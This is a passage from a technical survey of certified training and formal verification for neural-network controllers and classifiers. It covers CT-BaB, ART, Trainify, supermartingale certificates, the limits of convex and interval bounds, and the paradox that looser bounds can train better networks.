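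Comparing only verification times favours CT-BaB, because it moves part of the work into training. In the first version of the paper, training the quadrotor controller took 107 minutes on a single graphics card. If the revised training takes about as long, training and verification together still take almost two hours. CT-BaB cuts verification time from 66 minutes to 49 seconds, which is about 80 times faster, but the whole process would be 80 times faster only if counterexample-guided training took about six days. Training time matters less if engineers verify a controller many times, for example with different values of ρ.

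### How much of the gain comes from splitting

Comparing the two versions of the paper helps separate the effects on verification time. In the first version, which does not yet describe reusing the partition, verifying the quadrotor took 11.5 minutes for a region 16 times larger than that of Yang and colleagues. That is nearly six times faster than their 66 minutes, consistent with the fivefold saving Li and colleagues report. In the revised version, verification takes 49 seconds, about 14 times faster again. Reusing the partition is the most likely reason, although other details may also have changed.

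In the output-feedback results, the reported speedup on this machine also depends on having the saved partition. Without it, the controller from CT-BaB took over 12 hours to verify, compared with 8.9 hours for the one from counterexample-guided training. The region to verify was also far larger for the CT-BaB controller, so the longer time doesn't mean that certified training made the network harder to verify.

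The best evidence about the size of the region is an experiment that appears in the first version of the paper but not the revised one. Shi and colleagues trained the quadrotor controller in two other ways. One started with a very fine uniform grid and never split a box. The other split unproved boxes during training, but always along the longest edge.

| Splitting | Boxes proved, among those that may overlap S | Full proof | Volume of S |
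|---|---|---|---|
| Along the dimension with the lowest loss | 87% | yes | 54.39 |
| Fixed fine grid | 38% | no | 0.08 |
| Along the longest edge | 56% | no | 0.0095 |

The fixed grid had almost twice as many boxes as the successful run, so a lack of boxes did not cause its failure. By the end of training, S had shrunk so far that almost every box in the fixed grid lay outside it and met the property trivially. As a result, 99.95% of all its boxes were proved, against 88% in the successful run. When Shi and colleagues gave the region term more weight in these two variants, training did not converge, and attacks found many real violations.

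The longest-edge rule, whose choice of dimension depends on the units of the state variables, did badly even though it also adapts to the unproved boxes. The choice of which dimension to split therefore matters at least as much as the decision to split during training.

The counterexample-guided method used no boxes in training and produced a region of 3.29, about 40 times larger than the candidate region from the fixed grid. Certified training therefore needs well-chosen splits just to compete with it on this machine. Splitting is necessary for CT-BaB's larger region of 54.39, but it may not be the only cause of the increase. CT-BaB also has a different region term, which uses random states from the entire box instead of states chosen with an LQR solution. In addition, it starts from random weights, while the earlier methods usually start from an LQR controller with a small region of attraction.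 Training the counterexample-guided method with the new region term would show how much that term contributes.

### Loops that refine a grid under random disturbances

Wind or sensor noise makes the next state random, so V may not fall at every step. The certificate is then a supermartingale, a function whose expected value at the next state is lower than its current value. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) is one of several works that find such a function by alternating between a learner, which trains the network, and a verifier, which checks it on a grid.

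*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) checks the expected change in V at grid points and covers the states between them using a bound K on how fast that change can vary from state to state. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the expected change at any state differs by at most τ·K from its value at the nearest grid point. The verifier therefore requires the expected value of V to fall by more than τ·K at every grid point.

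If K = 5 and τ = 0.1, the required decrease is 0.5, so a grid point where V falls by 0.2 fails the check. On a grid ten times finer, the required decrease is 0.05, and the same point passes. But if V rises at a grid point, refining the grid will not help.

If V decreases at every grid point but by less than τ·K at some of them, the only problem may be that the grid is too coarse. The verifier then divides the failing cells into cells with a tenth of the spacing and checks those. If every smaller cell passes, the proof is complete. The program also refines the entire grid to a fifth of its spacing after four unsuccessful rounds of learning and checking.

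*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses a similar scheme for a network that represents the logarithm of the certificate. The verifier responds to failures by refining the grid locally. If it finds a "hard violation", a failure that refinement is not expected to fix, it stops refining and returns all the failures to the learner, which adjusts both the certificate and the controller.

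Unlike ART and CT-BaB, these loops thus try to determine whether a cell failed because the check was too coarse or because of a real violation before they refine it. However, the learner trains on failing points rather than on the gradient of a bound over a box. A single constant K for all states is also cruder than linear bounds computed separately for each box, so the grid may have to be fine even where V falls steeply.

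### Work since CT-BaB

Several papers from 2026 combine neural controllers with bounds or branch-and-bound, but they change different parts of the method. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) is the closest to certified training. It trains a controller together with a contraction metric, which measures the distance between two trajectories and is used to prove that they approach each other. Such a proof is useful when a machine has to follow a moving target and has no fixed equilibrium to return to. The training uses existing tools for bounding neural networks and gives formal guarantees.

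*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) keeps branch-and-bound but replaces the linear bounds with bounds from Taylor expansions, which use limits on the slope and curvature of a smooth network. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains with adversarial attacks instead of bounds and certifies robust dissipativity, a property that limits how much disturbances affect the machine.

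Counterexample-guided training is also still used. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, first train the controller to imitate an LQR controller, then train V for it, and finally train both together on states found by attacks. Their verifier works on a partition chosen in advance. On each cell, it uses α,β-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the equations of motion, but it represents every ReLU exactly with a binary variable. The only looseness then comes from the bounds on the equations of motion, but the solver is slower.

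Once the proof succeeds, the program enlarges the box in steps and checks only the new ring around the old box, without retraining. This can recover some of the region that the training box cuts off. But the starting point is more restrictive than in CT-BaB, because the proved region must fit entirely inside the box.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also examine how the form of V limits the shape of the region. One of their architectures keeps V between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from the equilibrium, for constants μ and ν. Every region V < c then contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside a ball of radius √(2c)/μ. If ν is twice μ, for example, the region can reach at most twice as far in one direction as in another, which is a poor fit for a machine that tolerates large errors in position but only small ones in speed. Their experiments cover a pendulum and path tracking, both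 with two state variables. They exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check, so, as they acknowledge, the result does not establish convergence to the equilibrium itself.

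## Training a network that acts the same throughout each piece

ART and CT-BaB both have to bound the network's outputs on every box, and the gap between these bounds and the true outputs causes many of their difficulties. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for bounds. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the limits of the box containing the state, instead of the state itself. The network's output is therefore the same throughout each box, and running the network once gives that output exactly.

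Their main example is the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. A weak car in a valley has to swing back and forth until it is fast enough to reach the hilltop on the right. Its state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. At each time step the controller chooses a force a, and the car moves according to

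p_next = p + v, v_next = v + a − 0.0025 · cos(3p).

Each step costs one point until the car reaches p = 0.45.

An ordinary controller takes the position p and velocity v as inputs, while Trainify's network takes the lower and upper limits of each for the box containing the current state. If the car is at p = 0.19 with v = 0.01, it is in the box with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, so the network receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. Every other state in the box produces the same four numbers and therefore the same action, regardless of the network's weights, number of layers or type of unit.

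### The loop

Trainify starts from a uniform grid of boxes and repeats four steps:

1. Train the network. The program looks up the box that contains the current state, runs the network on its limits, applies the resulting action to the real state, and adjusts the weights with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Find out which boxes each box can lead to. Beginning with the box of starting states, the program computes the range of possible next states and records every box that overlaps this range. It does the same for each newly found box until there are no new ones.
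3. Check the property on the resulting graph with a model checker, a program that tests whether all paths through a finite graph satisfy a condition on their course over time.
4. If the property fails, split the boxes where it fails and train again.

Suppose the network chooses a = 0.001 on the box above. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22. Since cos(3p) falls from 1 at p = 0 to about 0.825 at p = 0.2, the next velocity lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (Jin and colleagues give −0.0035 to 0.0165, which doesn't follow from their formula and omits some real successors.) On a grid of equal boxes, these position and velocity ranges overlap four boxes: the original box, its right-hand neighbour, and the two boxes below them, which have negative velocities. The graph gets an arrow from the original box to each of these four.

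The properties concern whole runs instead of single outputs. A safety property says that something bad never happens, such as the car's velocity being 0.02 or less when it is within 0.05 of position 0.2. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as the car passing position 0.45. As in CEGAR, a proof on the graph also covers the real car, but a counterexample may be spurious.

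If the car can reach the example box, the safety property fails there, because the box contains positions above 0.15 with velocities of at most 0.02. Halving the position range gives one piece from 0 to 0.1, where the property doesn't apply, and another from 0.1 to 0.2, where it still fails. Splitting makes the check more precise in both ART and Trainify, but in Trainify it also makes the controller more flexible, because the network can output a different action on each piece.

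To avoid the 2ⁿ pieces that come from halving all n dimensions, Trainify splits only along those that the property mentions.

### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on the mountain car, a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole (cart-pole), Tora (a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside), and two small nonlinear systems, B1 and B2, that have to reach a target region. With two network sizes for some tasks, there were 16 combinations of network and property, and Trainify proved all of them. When they trained networks of the same sizes conventionally, Verisig 2.0, which bounds the network and the dynamics together, proved 8 of the 16.

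The comparison doesn't show that the other eight networks were unsafe. Verisig did not support the type of property in six cases and returned "unknown" in the other two, both on B2. Simulations found that those two networks missed the target. They also found violations for the conventional cart-pole network, but none in the remaining five cases or for Trainify's networks.

The table gives average verification times per round of the loop for some of the combinations.

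| Task | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 s | 45.5 s |
| Mountain car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 s | 3,709 s |
| B1, reach the target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 s | 4.6 s |
| B1, reach the target | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28.2 s |
| Tora, stay in range | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Tora, stay in range | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |
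| Cart-pole, stay in range | 3 × 64 | 3,266 s | not supported |

Network size hardly affects Trainify's verification time, because the program runs the network only once per box. The number of reachable boxes matters far more. Cart-pole has four state variables and takes almost an hour per round, though its network is fairly small. Verisig was faster than Trainify on B1. Jin and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, so the total times could be much longer than those in the table.

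Trainify's networks, which act the same throughout each box, performed about as well as conventional ones. In ten comparisons, their average reward was higher in four, equal in four and lower in two, both on B2 (−29 against −26, and −27 against −24). They also lost reward more slowly when Jin and colleagues added moderate noise to the states, since a slightly wrong state usually lies in the same box as the true one.

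### Looseness in the dynamics

The network's output is now exact, but the range of next states is still approximate. In the mountain car example, the box has an arrow to itself, so the graph contains a path that stays in the box forever and never reaches the hilltop. If the box is reachable, the liveness property still fails on the graph, even though the car cannot follow this path. With a = 0.001, its velocity falls by at least 0.00106 at every step in the box, so it must leave within 19 steps.

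Trainify would split this box along the position, the only variable in the property. As long as the action stays the same, this can never remove the arrow, because the program computes the ranges for position and velocity separately, and on each slice both ranges still overlap the slice. Splitting the velocity into slices narrower than 0.00106 would remove it. So for this property, either the initial grid must be fine enough in velocity or the car must learn to avoid such boxes.

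Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, argue that the network usually adds more looseness than the dynamics. They ran Polar, a tool for conventional networks, on a system with two state variables. After three time steps, the error term was ±0.98 for the network and ±0.17 for the dynamics. After four, it was ±4.47 and ±0.46. The network's error is in the action and the dynamics' error is in the state, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the network's error grew much faster. Their own tool, BBReach, also trains networks that are constant on each box. It follows the set of reachable states through continuous time instead of building a graph, and merges neighbouring boxes to keep their number down.

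### Other costs

The action can jump at the edge between two boxes, so a small sensor error there may change it abruptly. Any controller for cart-pole has such jumps, because the only actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. For continuous actions, having to use the same action throughout a box is a restriction. For example, the moving point from the previous section follows x_next = x + 0.1u, and the controller has to use a single u on any box with the origin in its interior. If u = 0, every point in the box stays where it is, and if u is anything else, the origin is not an equilibrium. Either way, the point cannot converge to the origin from everywhere in the box, so the stability property of CT-BaB fails. The properties that Jin and colleagues tested only require the system to reach a region or stay in one.

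Trainify also needs a formula for the dynamics, which ART does not, and assumes that each action has exactly one outcome. The proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the formula describes that machine accurately.

Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is real, because that would require finding a starting state that leads to the failing box, and the graph records only which boxes follow which. Jin and colleagues therefore split every failing box and accept the extra rounds, arguing that finer boxes improve the controller's performance. They prove that the check is sound but do not prove that the loop ends.

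### The earlier version with a fixed grid

In the version published as *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the engineer chose the box size before training and the program never split the boxes. Coarse boxes were enough for the pendulum, but the mountain car and cart-pole earned more reward with finer ones. The mountain car grid had boxes 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 wide in velocity, or about 25 billion over the whole state space. The car could reach only 1.3 million of them from a starting range 0.0001 wide. Checking that it always reaches the hilltop took 1,154 seconds.

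This version could also allow for disturbances by widening the range of next states. Adding a position error of up to 0.0001 per step tripled the number of reachable boxes to 3.9 million and the time to 3,742 seconds.

The checks for cart-pole and for a platoon of four cars stopped at a limit of 10 million boxes, after about four and six hours respectively. Jin and colleagues call these properties partially verified, but they are not proven, because a violation could lie in any box the program hadn't reached. One pendulum property requires that whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity must eventually be at least zero. It failed because the computed range of next states was too loose and included a box that the real pendulum would not have entered.

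### Does splitting teach the network to obey?

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, criticise methods that alternate between training and verification. They argue that each verification is slow and provides too little information, often just one counterexample or a signal to keep training. They object to Trainify specifically because it splits boxes but does nothing to discourage forbidden actions.

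One property tested with Trainify, for example, is that the network must not accelerate left when the mountain car is at the bottom of the valley and moving quickly to the right. If the network accelerates left on some box, Trainify splits the box and trains again with the same reward. That reward doesn't penalise the forbidden action, so the new network may well repeat it on both halves. ART's violation loss would directly push the weights away from the action. For a property such as reaching a target, the reward already favours the required behaviour, so retraining is more likely to help.

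The experiments fit this explanation. Yang, Zheng and Chen used the same six tasks, with two network sizes for Tora, but mostly different properties. Trainify's networks satisfied the two target properties (B1 and B2) and the pendulum property, but failed on the properties for mountain car, cart-pole and both Tora networks. Conventional training had the same successes and failures. The rival method, Reintrainer, succeeded on all seven.

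Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Jin and colleagues proved a similar Tora property for Trainify networks of the same sizes, and Verisig proved it for conventional networks. A completed Trainify run should end with a proof, so the failed runs must have stopped early or checked a different condition, unless one of the verifiers is wrong. According to Yang, Zheng and Chen, the Trainify code uses hand-written conditions instead of reading the temporal formulas, which makes it harder to apply to new properties.

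With its original settings, Trainify needed 2 to 47 times as many simulated steps as Reintrainer on every task except B2, where it needed fewer. But it trained faster than Reintrainer on the mountain car, cart-pole and B2 tasks.

Reintrainer leaves the network's inputs unchanged and lowers the reward when an action breaks the property. The penalty depends on how deep the state lies inside the region where the property applies, and on how far the property is from holding. If the output should be above 0 but the verifier can only prove that it is above −5, that distance is 5. In 20 training runs on the pendulum, this penalty gave an average reward of −144.8, close to the −146.5 of conventional training, while a fixed penalty gave −153.7.

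### Other ways to get constant pieces

Rounding a network's inputs makes its output constant on each cell of the input domain, without retraining. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes a rounding layer placed in front of a trained ACAS Xu network, so that the verifier has to check at most one input per cell. Because the ACAS Xu networks approximate a lookup table, the cells can be chosen so that rounding leaves the table's points unchanged.

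Another option is to keep the ordinary network and look for regions where it already acts the same throughout. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by dividing sets of states into subsets within which the network's behaviour is the same. Jin and colleagues consider this computationally demanding, because finding the subsets requires branch-and-bound and bounds on the network's output.

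*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a decision tree, which compares one state variable at a time with a threshold. A tree also gives the same output throughout each box, but the edges of its boxes are learned. VESPA alternates between verification and training, and trains on the failures that verification finds.

Training only on the states where the failure appears would often start too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that a state can be safe and yet have no available action that keeps the next state safe. VESPA therefore traces each failure back through earlier steps and starts about half of its new training runs from the regions it finds there.

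In 53 of 60 runs on a version of the mountain car with continuous forces, this turned an unsafe controller into one proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position the task allows. On cart-pole, which was harder, VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of the required 200. The same loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to achieve what VESPA achieved in two, which supports the argument that failures should guide the training as well as the splitting. VESPA's "unsafe" verdicts can still be wrong, because it also has to enclose the sets of reachable states in simpler shapes.

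## How tight the bounds must be

An output bound proves a single inequality on a box exactly when its gap is no larger than the network's margin there. If the property joins several inequalities by "and", this must hold for each of them. With the shortcut for "or", it must hold for at least one alternative on the whole box. Splitting usually reduces the gap without changing the network. Training can change both the gap and the margin, and improving one can worsen the other.

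The repaired radar network, with 7 added to y₁, has a margin of 0.625, and separate intervals have a gap of 5.5. Adding 12 instead would widen the margin to 5.625, which exceeds the gap, so even this crude bound would prove the property on the undivided box. But the car would also report many objects outside the region, which it should ignore.

Training could shrink the gap instead. Merged intervals have a gap of 2.5 because both hidden units depend on the speed v. Setting the weight of v in the first unit to zero removes this shared dependence and reduces the gap to zero. But that weight also made the network safer. Without it, the margin falls by 2.5 to −1.875, so the network breaks the property and the bound is unchanged. Shrinking the gap therefore helps only if the margin falls by less than the gap does.

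### How fast gaps close

A linear layer multiplies the radius of an interval by |W|, and a ReLU never widens an interval. On a box of width w, the final interval is therefore at most L·w wide, for some constant L that depends on the weights, and the gap cannot exceed that width. Wang and colleagues similarly show that if the program cuts every input's range into N equal parts, the combined output interval is at most 2L·w/N wider than the real output range.

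Halving the boxes thus halves the limit, and in general interval arithmetic can't do better. If x lies in a box of width w, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −w to w, although the value is always 0. Each bound is off by w, however small the box is.

Linear bounds tighten faster on smooth functions as the box shrinks. They replace each curved step of the computation with straight lines. If the step's second derivative never exceeds M in size and its input range has width r, a well-chosen line stays within M·r²/8 of the curve. These are the only errors, because the rest of the computation is linear and the program can maximise a linear function over a box exactly. Each r is at most a constant times the box's width w, so the errors total at most C·w² for some constant C. Halving w therefore divides this limit by four. The same holds if the program computes the ranges of the hidden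 layers with intervals, as Shi and colleagues do in CT-BaB. This makes C larger, but the ranges still shrink in proportion to w.

The moving point from the section on controllers shows the difference. Along one coordinate, x_next = 0.9x and V = x², so for κ = 0.1 the program has to prove that 0.81x² − 0.9x² is never positive. On a box from a to a + w, with a > 0, intervals bound the two terms separately and give an upper limit of 0.81(a + w)² − 0.9a². This limit is positive, and the proof fails, once w exceeds about 0.05a. Linear bounds replace each square with a line. At x = a, where the margin is 0.09a², the lines add an error of 0.225w², so the proof succeeds for boxes up to 0.63a wide.

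With either bound, the size of a box has to shrink in proportion to its distance from the equilibrium. A box that contains the equilibrium has a margin of zero, so the proof fails if the bound is even slightly loose. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid the problem by leaving out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

ReLUs are not smooth at zero, so the quadratic rate does not apply to them. For an unstable ReLU with inputs from l to u, the upper line is furthest from the function at z = 0. The formula that Ferrari and colleagues use for this line gives a distance of u·|l|/(u + |l|) there. For a fixed range r = u + |l|, this distance reaches its maximum of r/4 when zero is in the middle of the range. In the radar network, the range is 7 and the distance is 1.607, just under the maximum of 1.75.

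The error of an unstable ReLU therefore falls only in proportion to the box's width, but it disappears once the box is small enough to fix the sign of z. Cutting both sides of the radar box into 10 parts gives 100 boxes, and the line v = θ, where the second ReLU switches, runs through 12 of them. With 100 parts per side, it runs through 120 of 10,000. Linear bounds are exact on all the other boxes, whereas separate intervals have a gap of 0.3 to 0.55 on every box in the 10-by-10 split. A realistic network has hundreds of such lines, so its boxes must be much smaller before most of them contain no line.

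### What convex bounds cannot do

Intervals, linear bounds and the zonotopes described earlier all treat each ReLU separately. The tightest convex set that does this for an unstable ReLU is the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a simple example in which even the triangle is too loose. The maximum of two numbers is

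max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper line is relu(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. The bound on the maximum is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, although the real maximum is 1. Baader and others proved in 2024 that no ReLU network that computes this maximum has exact triangle bounds, a limit known as the single-neuron convex barrier.

Splitting the domain into boxes reduces the error but doesn't remove it. On a square of width w on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the gap is w/2, a quarter of the ReLU's input range. Proving that the maximum is at most 1.1 therefore requires the square at the top corner to be no wider than 0.2. No finite number of boxes is enough to prove that the maximum is at most 1, where the margin is zero.

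A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons jointly. In this example, x₁ is at most 1, so the relaxation can bound relu(x₁ − x₂) by 1 − x₂, which gives the exact maximum. Ferrari and colleagues combined such constraints with splits on ReLUs in verification, and raised certified accuracy by as much as 28% on difficult networks.

However, Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete too. Their construction works with a single input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes u₁ = x + 1 and u₂ = relu(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). Any convex set that contains this bent path also contains the straight line between its ends, including the point (1, 0.5). Now let the remaining layers compute

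2·|u₁ − 1| + 2·|u₂ − 0.5|.

The output is 0 at (1, 0.5) but at least 1 everywhere on the real path. A layer-by-layer relaxation therefore cannot give a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it links within a layer. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers have the same weakness unless they span the whole network. If a relaxation covers any fixed share less than 100% of the layers, one can add layers that pass their input on unchanged until the two halves of the example are too far apart for any constraint to link them. A relaxation that covers all layers at once gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

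The theorem shows only that every such relaxation fails on some network. Adding ReLUs that clip a network's output to its real range gives another network that computes the same function on the region and has exact layerwise multi-neuron bounds. This doesn't help with verification, because one has to know the range first, but it matters for training because requiring exact multi-neuron bounds does not restrict which functions a ReLU network can compute, whereas requiring exact single-neuron bounds rules out even the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest training with multi-neuron bounds, which researchers in certified training have so far used only for verification.

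### Polytopes and boxes

In the example with the bent path, a cut at x = 0 removes the whole error. Each half of the path is straight, so the smallest convex set around it contains no extra points.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a program divides the input region into finitely many convex polytopes (convex sets with flat faces), and the image of each one is still a convex polytope after every layer, then the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on every piece. The lowest and highest bounds across all pieces are then the network's true minimum and maximum. Such a division always exists because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and each of them meets this condition.

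A multi-neuron relaxation may need fewer pieces than a single-neuron one. In the procedure that Mao and colleagues analyse, splitting must continue until every ReLU is stable if the relaxation is single-neuron. With the multi-neuron relaxation, it can stop as soon as the images are convex, so in the worst case it needs no more pieces. The multi-neuron relaxation needs only one piece for the maximum of two numbers, and exponentially fewer pieces than DeepPoly in another of their examples.

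ART and CT-BaB split only into boxes, and some boxes always straddle a slanted switching line such as v = θ. The gap on those boxes may never reach zero, so splitting into boxes is guaranteed to work only if the margin is positive. Splitting into suitable polytopes can also settle a property whose margin is exactly zero. This difference usually doesn't matter in training, because the weights can change until the margin is positive, but it does matter when the property itself forces the margin to zero, as the decrease condition does at the equilibrium.

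### What intervals can and cannot prove

Intervals are looser than any of these relaxations, yet they are sufficient in principle. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020, as Mao and colleagues summarise, that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds are accurate to within ε. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real computers do.

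Suppose a continuous piecewise linear function satisfies an inequality on the whole region with a positive margin. The theorem implies that, if ε is small enough compared with that margin, there is a network that approximates the function and for which plain intervals prove the inequality without splitting the region. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of this network or provide a way to find it by training. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, cite a result that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

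Their own main theorem is negative. Take the three points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, and require a negative output at the outer points and a positive one at 0. The most robust network possible changes sign exactly halfway between the points, at −1 and 1. Such a network is easy to build, for example

1 − |x| = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x),

but intervals cannot fully prove its robustness. On the range from −b to b, the real minimum is 1 − b. Intervals give 1 − 2b, because they allow both ReLUs to have the value b at the same time. They prove that the output is positive only for b below 0.5, although it is positive for every b below 1.

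Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has this problem. They show that because the network must output zero at both −1 and 1, the interval bound also includes zero on some range strictly between them. The real output is positive on that range, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

The theorem assumes that interval analysis bounds each range in one piece and that the proof must work arbitrarily close to the points where the output changes sign, where the margin shrinks to zero. It does not apply if the proof only has to work at least a fixed distance from those points, so it does not contradict the positive result of 2020.

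Splitting removes the first assumption. In the example, a cut at 0 is enough, because on the half from 0 to b the second ReLU is always zero and the interval bound is exactly 1 − b. For any other network with the correct signs, the margin is positive on each closed range strictly between −1 and 1, so enough cuts will complete the proof, by the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues keeps a fixed distance from the sign changes but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, the required outputs alternate between −1 and 1, and the network's output must have the right sign within a distance α of each point. With at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), interval bounds cannot prove this for any such network. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 25 points.

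Every change of direction requires additional slopes, and ReLUs that have switched on stay on at all later points, so their slopes accumulate. These slopes cancel in the function itself, but interval bounds add up their absolute values, so the gap grows with the number of points. A second hidden layer avoids this limit. Splitting also avoids it, because the gap on each piece still falls in proportion to the piece's width.

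Mirman and colleagues offer these theorems as an explanation for why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. This is not convincing, because neither theorem covers image classifiers, which have many layers and for which the required radius is small and fixed. Mao and colleagues also report a result closer to the practical difficulty, which is that intervals give good bounds only if training strongly restricts the signs of the weights. Such restrictions can make a network less safe. In the radar network, the only way to make the merged interval bound exact by changing that one weight was to give up a connection that made the network safer.

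### Why looser bounds can train better networks

For several years, experiments on image classifiers showed that training with tighter bounds produced worse networks, which is surprising if loose bounds force training to give up useful connections. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and verified each network with the bound it was trained on. To compare tightness, they applied all five to one ordinary MNIST network at a range of radii and combined the shares of images proved robust into a score that is higher for tighter bounds.

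| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Intervals for unstable ReLUs only (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval ranges for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The last two columns give the share of test images proved robust. A tighter bound gave a higher share than intervals in only one of the six combinations of dataset and network, 41.1% compared with 40.4%.

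If one bound is always at least as tight as another, then with the same weights it verifies every image that the other verifies. With a perfect optimiser, training on the tighter bound would therefore never give a worse result. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the worse results seen with tighter bounds come from the search for good weights, not from tightness itself, and they identify two properties of a bound that make this search harder.

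CROWN's lower bound can jump when a weight changes slightly, because the slope of its lower line can switch between 0 and 1. For example, take the output relu(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. If w is just below 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. If w is just above 0, it uses slope 1 and the lower bound drops to about 0, although the real minimum is still 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval and zonotope bounds have no such jumps.

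The other property is sensitivity. The zonotope slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights, and this dependence compounds from layer to layer. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the interval bound changes piecewise linearly, while zonotope and CROWN bounds change like a ratio of polynomials. The degree is at most 2·3^B·M^(B+1) for M neurons per layer, where B is one less than the number of hidden layers. Such a function can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, the maximum degree is about 7.6 trillion. But this is only an upper limit, and ART successfully trained networks of this size with DeepPoly.

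In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues confirmed that looseness alone is harmful by widening the intervals before every ReLU by ω on each side. The share of MNIST images proved robust fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 13.4% at ω = 5. They also tested slightly tighter variants that had jumps. At ω = 1, a variant with few jumps did better than the smooth one (81.8%), while one with very many did much worse (57.0%). Tightness and smoothness both matter, and which matters more depends on the case. When they modified the tight bounds to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, another property often got worse, and none of the modified bounds beat intervals.

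Later methods deal with the paradox in different ways. SABR and AD-CERT keep the well-behaved interval loss but no longer require it to cover the worst case. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the tight bounds and averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local minima.

### The paradox on split regions

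All these experiments concern small neighbourhoods of images, which the programs do not split. Splitting should favour tight bounds, because the jumps and the complicated ratios come only from unstable ReLUs, and a small box has fewer of them. Once every ReLU on a box is stable, the gradient of CROWN and zonotope bounds is the network's own, whereas the gradient of interval bounds can still push some weights the wrong way. But only the boxes that the program has not yet proved contribute to the violation loss, and these probably contain more unstable ReLUs than the rest. Splitting may therefore weaken the paradox without removing it.

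The published experiments do not show how tight the bounds must be. Lin and colleagues used DeepPoly in all their ART experiments, with and without splitting. Shi and colleagues trained controllers with CT-BaB using CROWN and interval ranges for the hidden layers, a combination that did worse than intervals in five of the six image tests. Yet these controllers had much larger proved regions than those from earlier methods, so relatively tight bounds can work well on split regions. However, the controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, which limits how complicated the loss can become. Neither group trained the same networks with plain intervals for comparison.

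The ACAS Xu repairs with exact output sets preserved the networks' behaviour better than ART did, which suggests that tightness helps with global properties, but that method also uses a different loss. A direct test would train one network with each type of bound, using the same splitting rule. It should give each type the same computing time rather than the same number of boxes, because interval bounds are so quick to compute that a program could process many more boxes in that time.

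## How depth and dimension multiply the pieces

How tight a bound is limits how wide each box can be, and the number of inputs determines how many boxes of that width are needed to cover the region. A bound that is tight enough for two inputs can require too many boxes to be practical with eight.

### Boxes in a uniform grid

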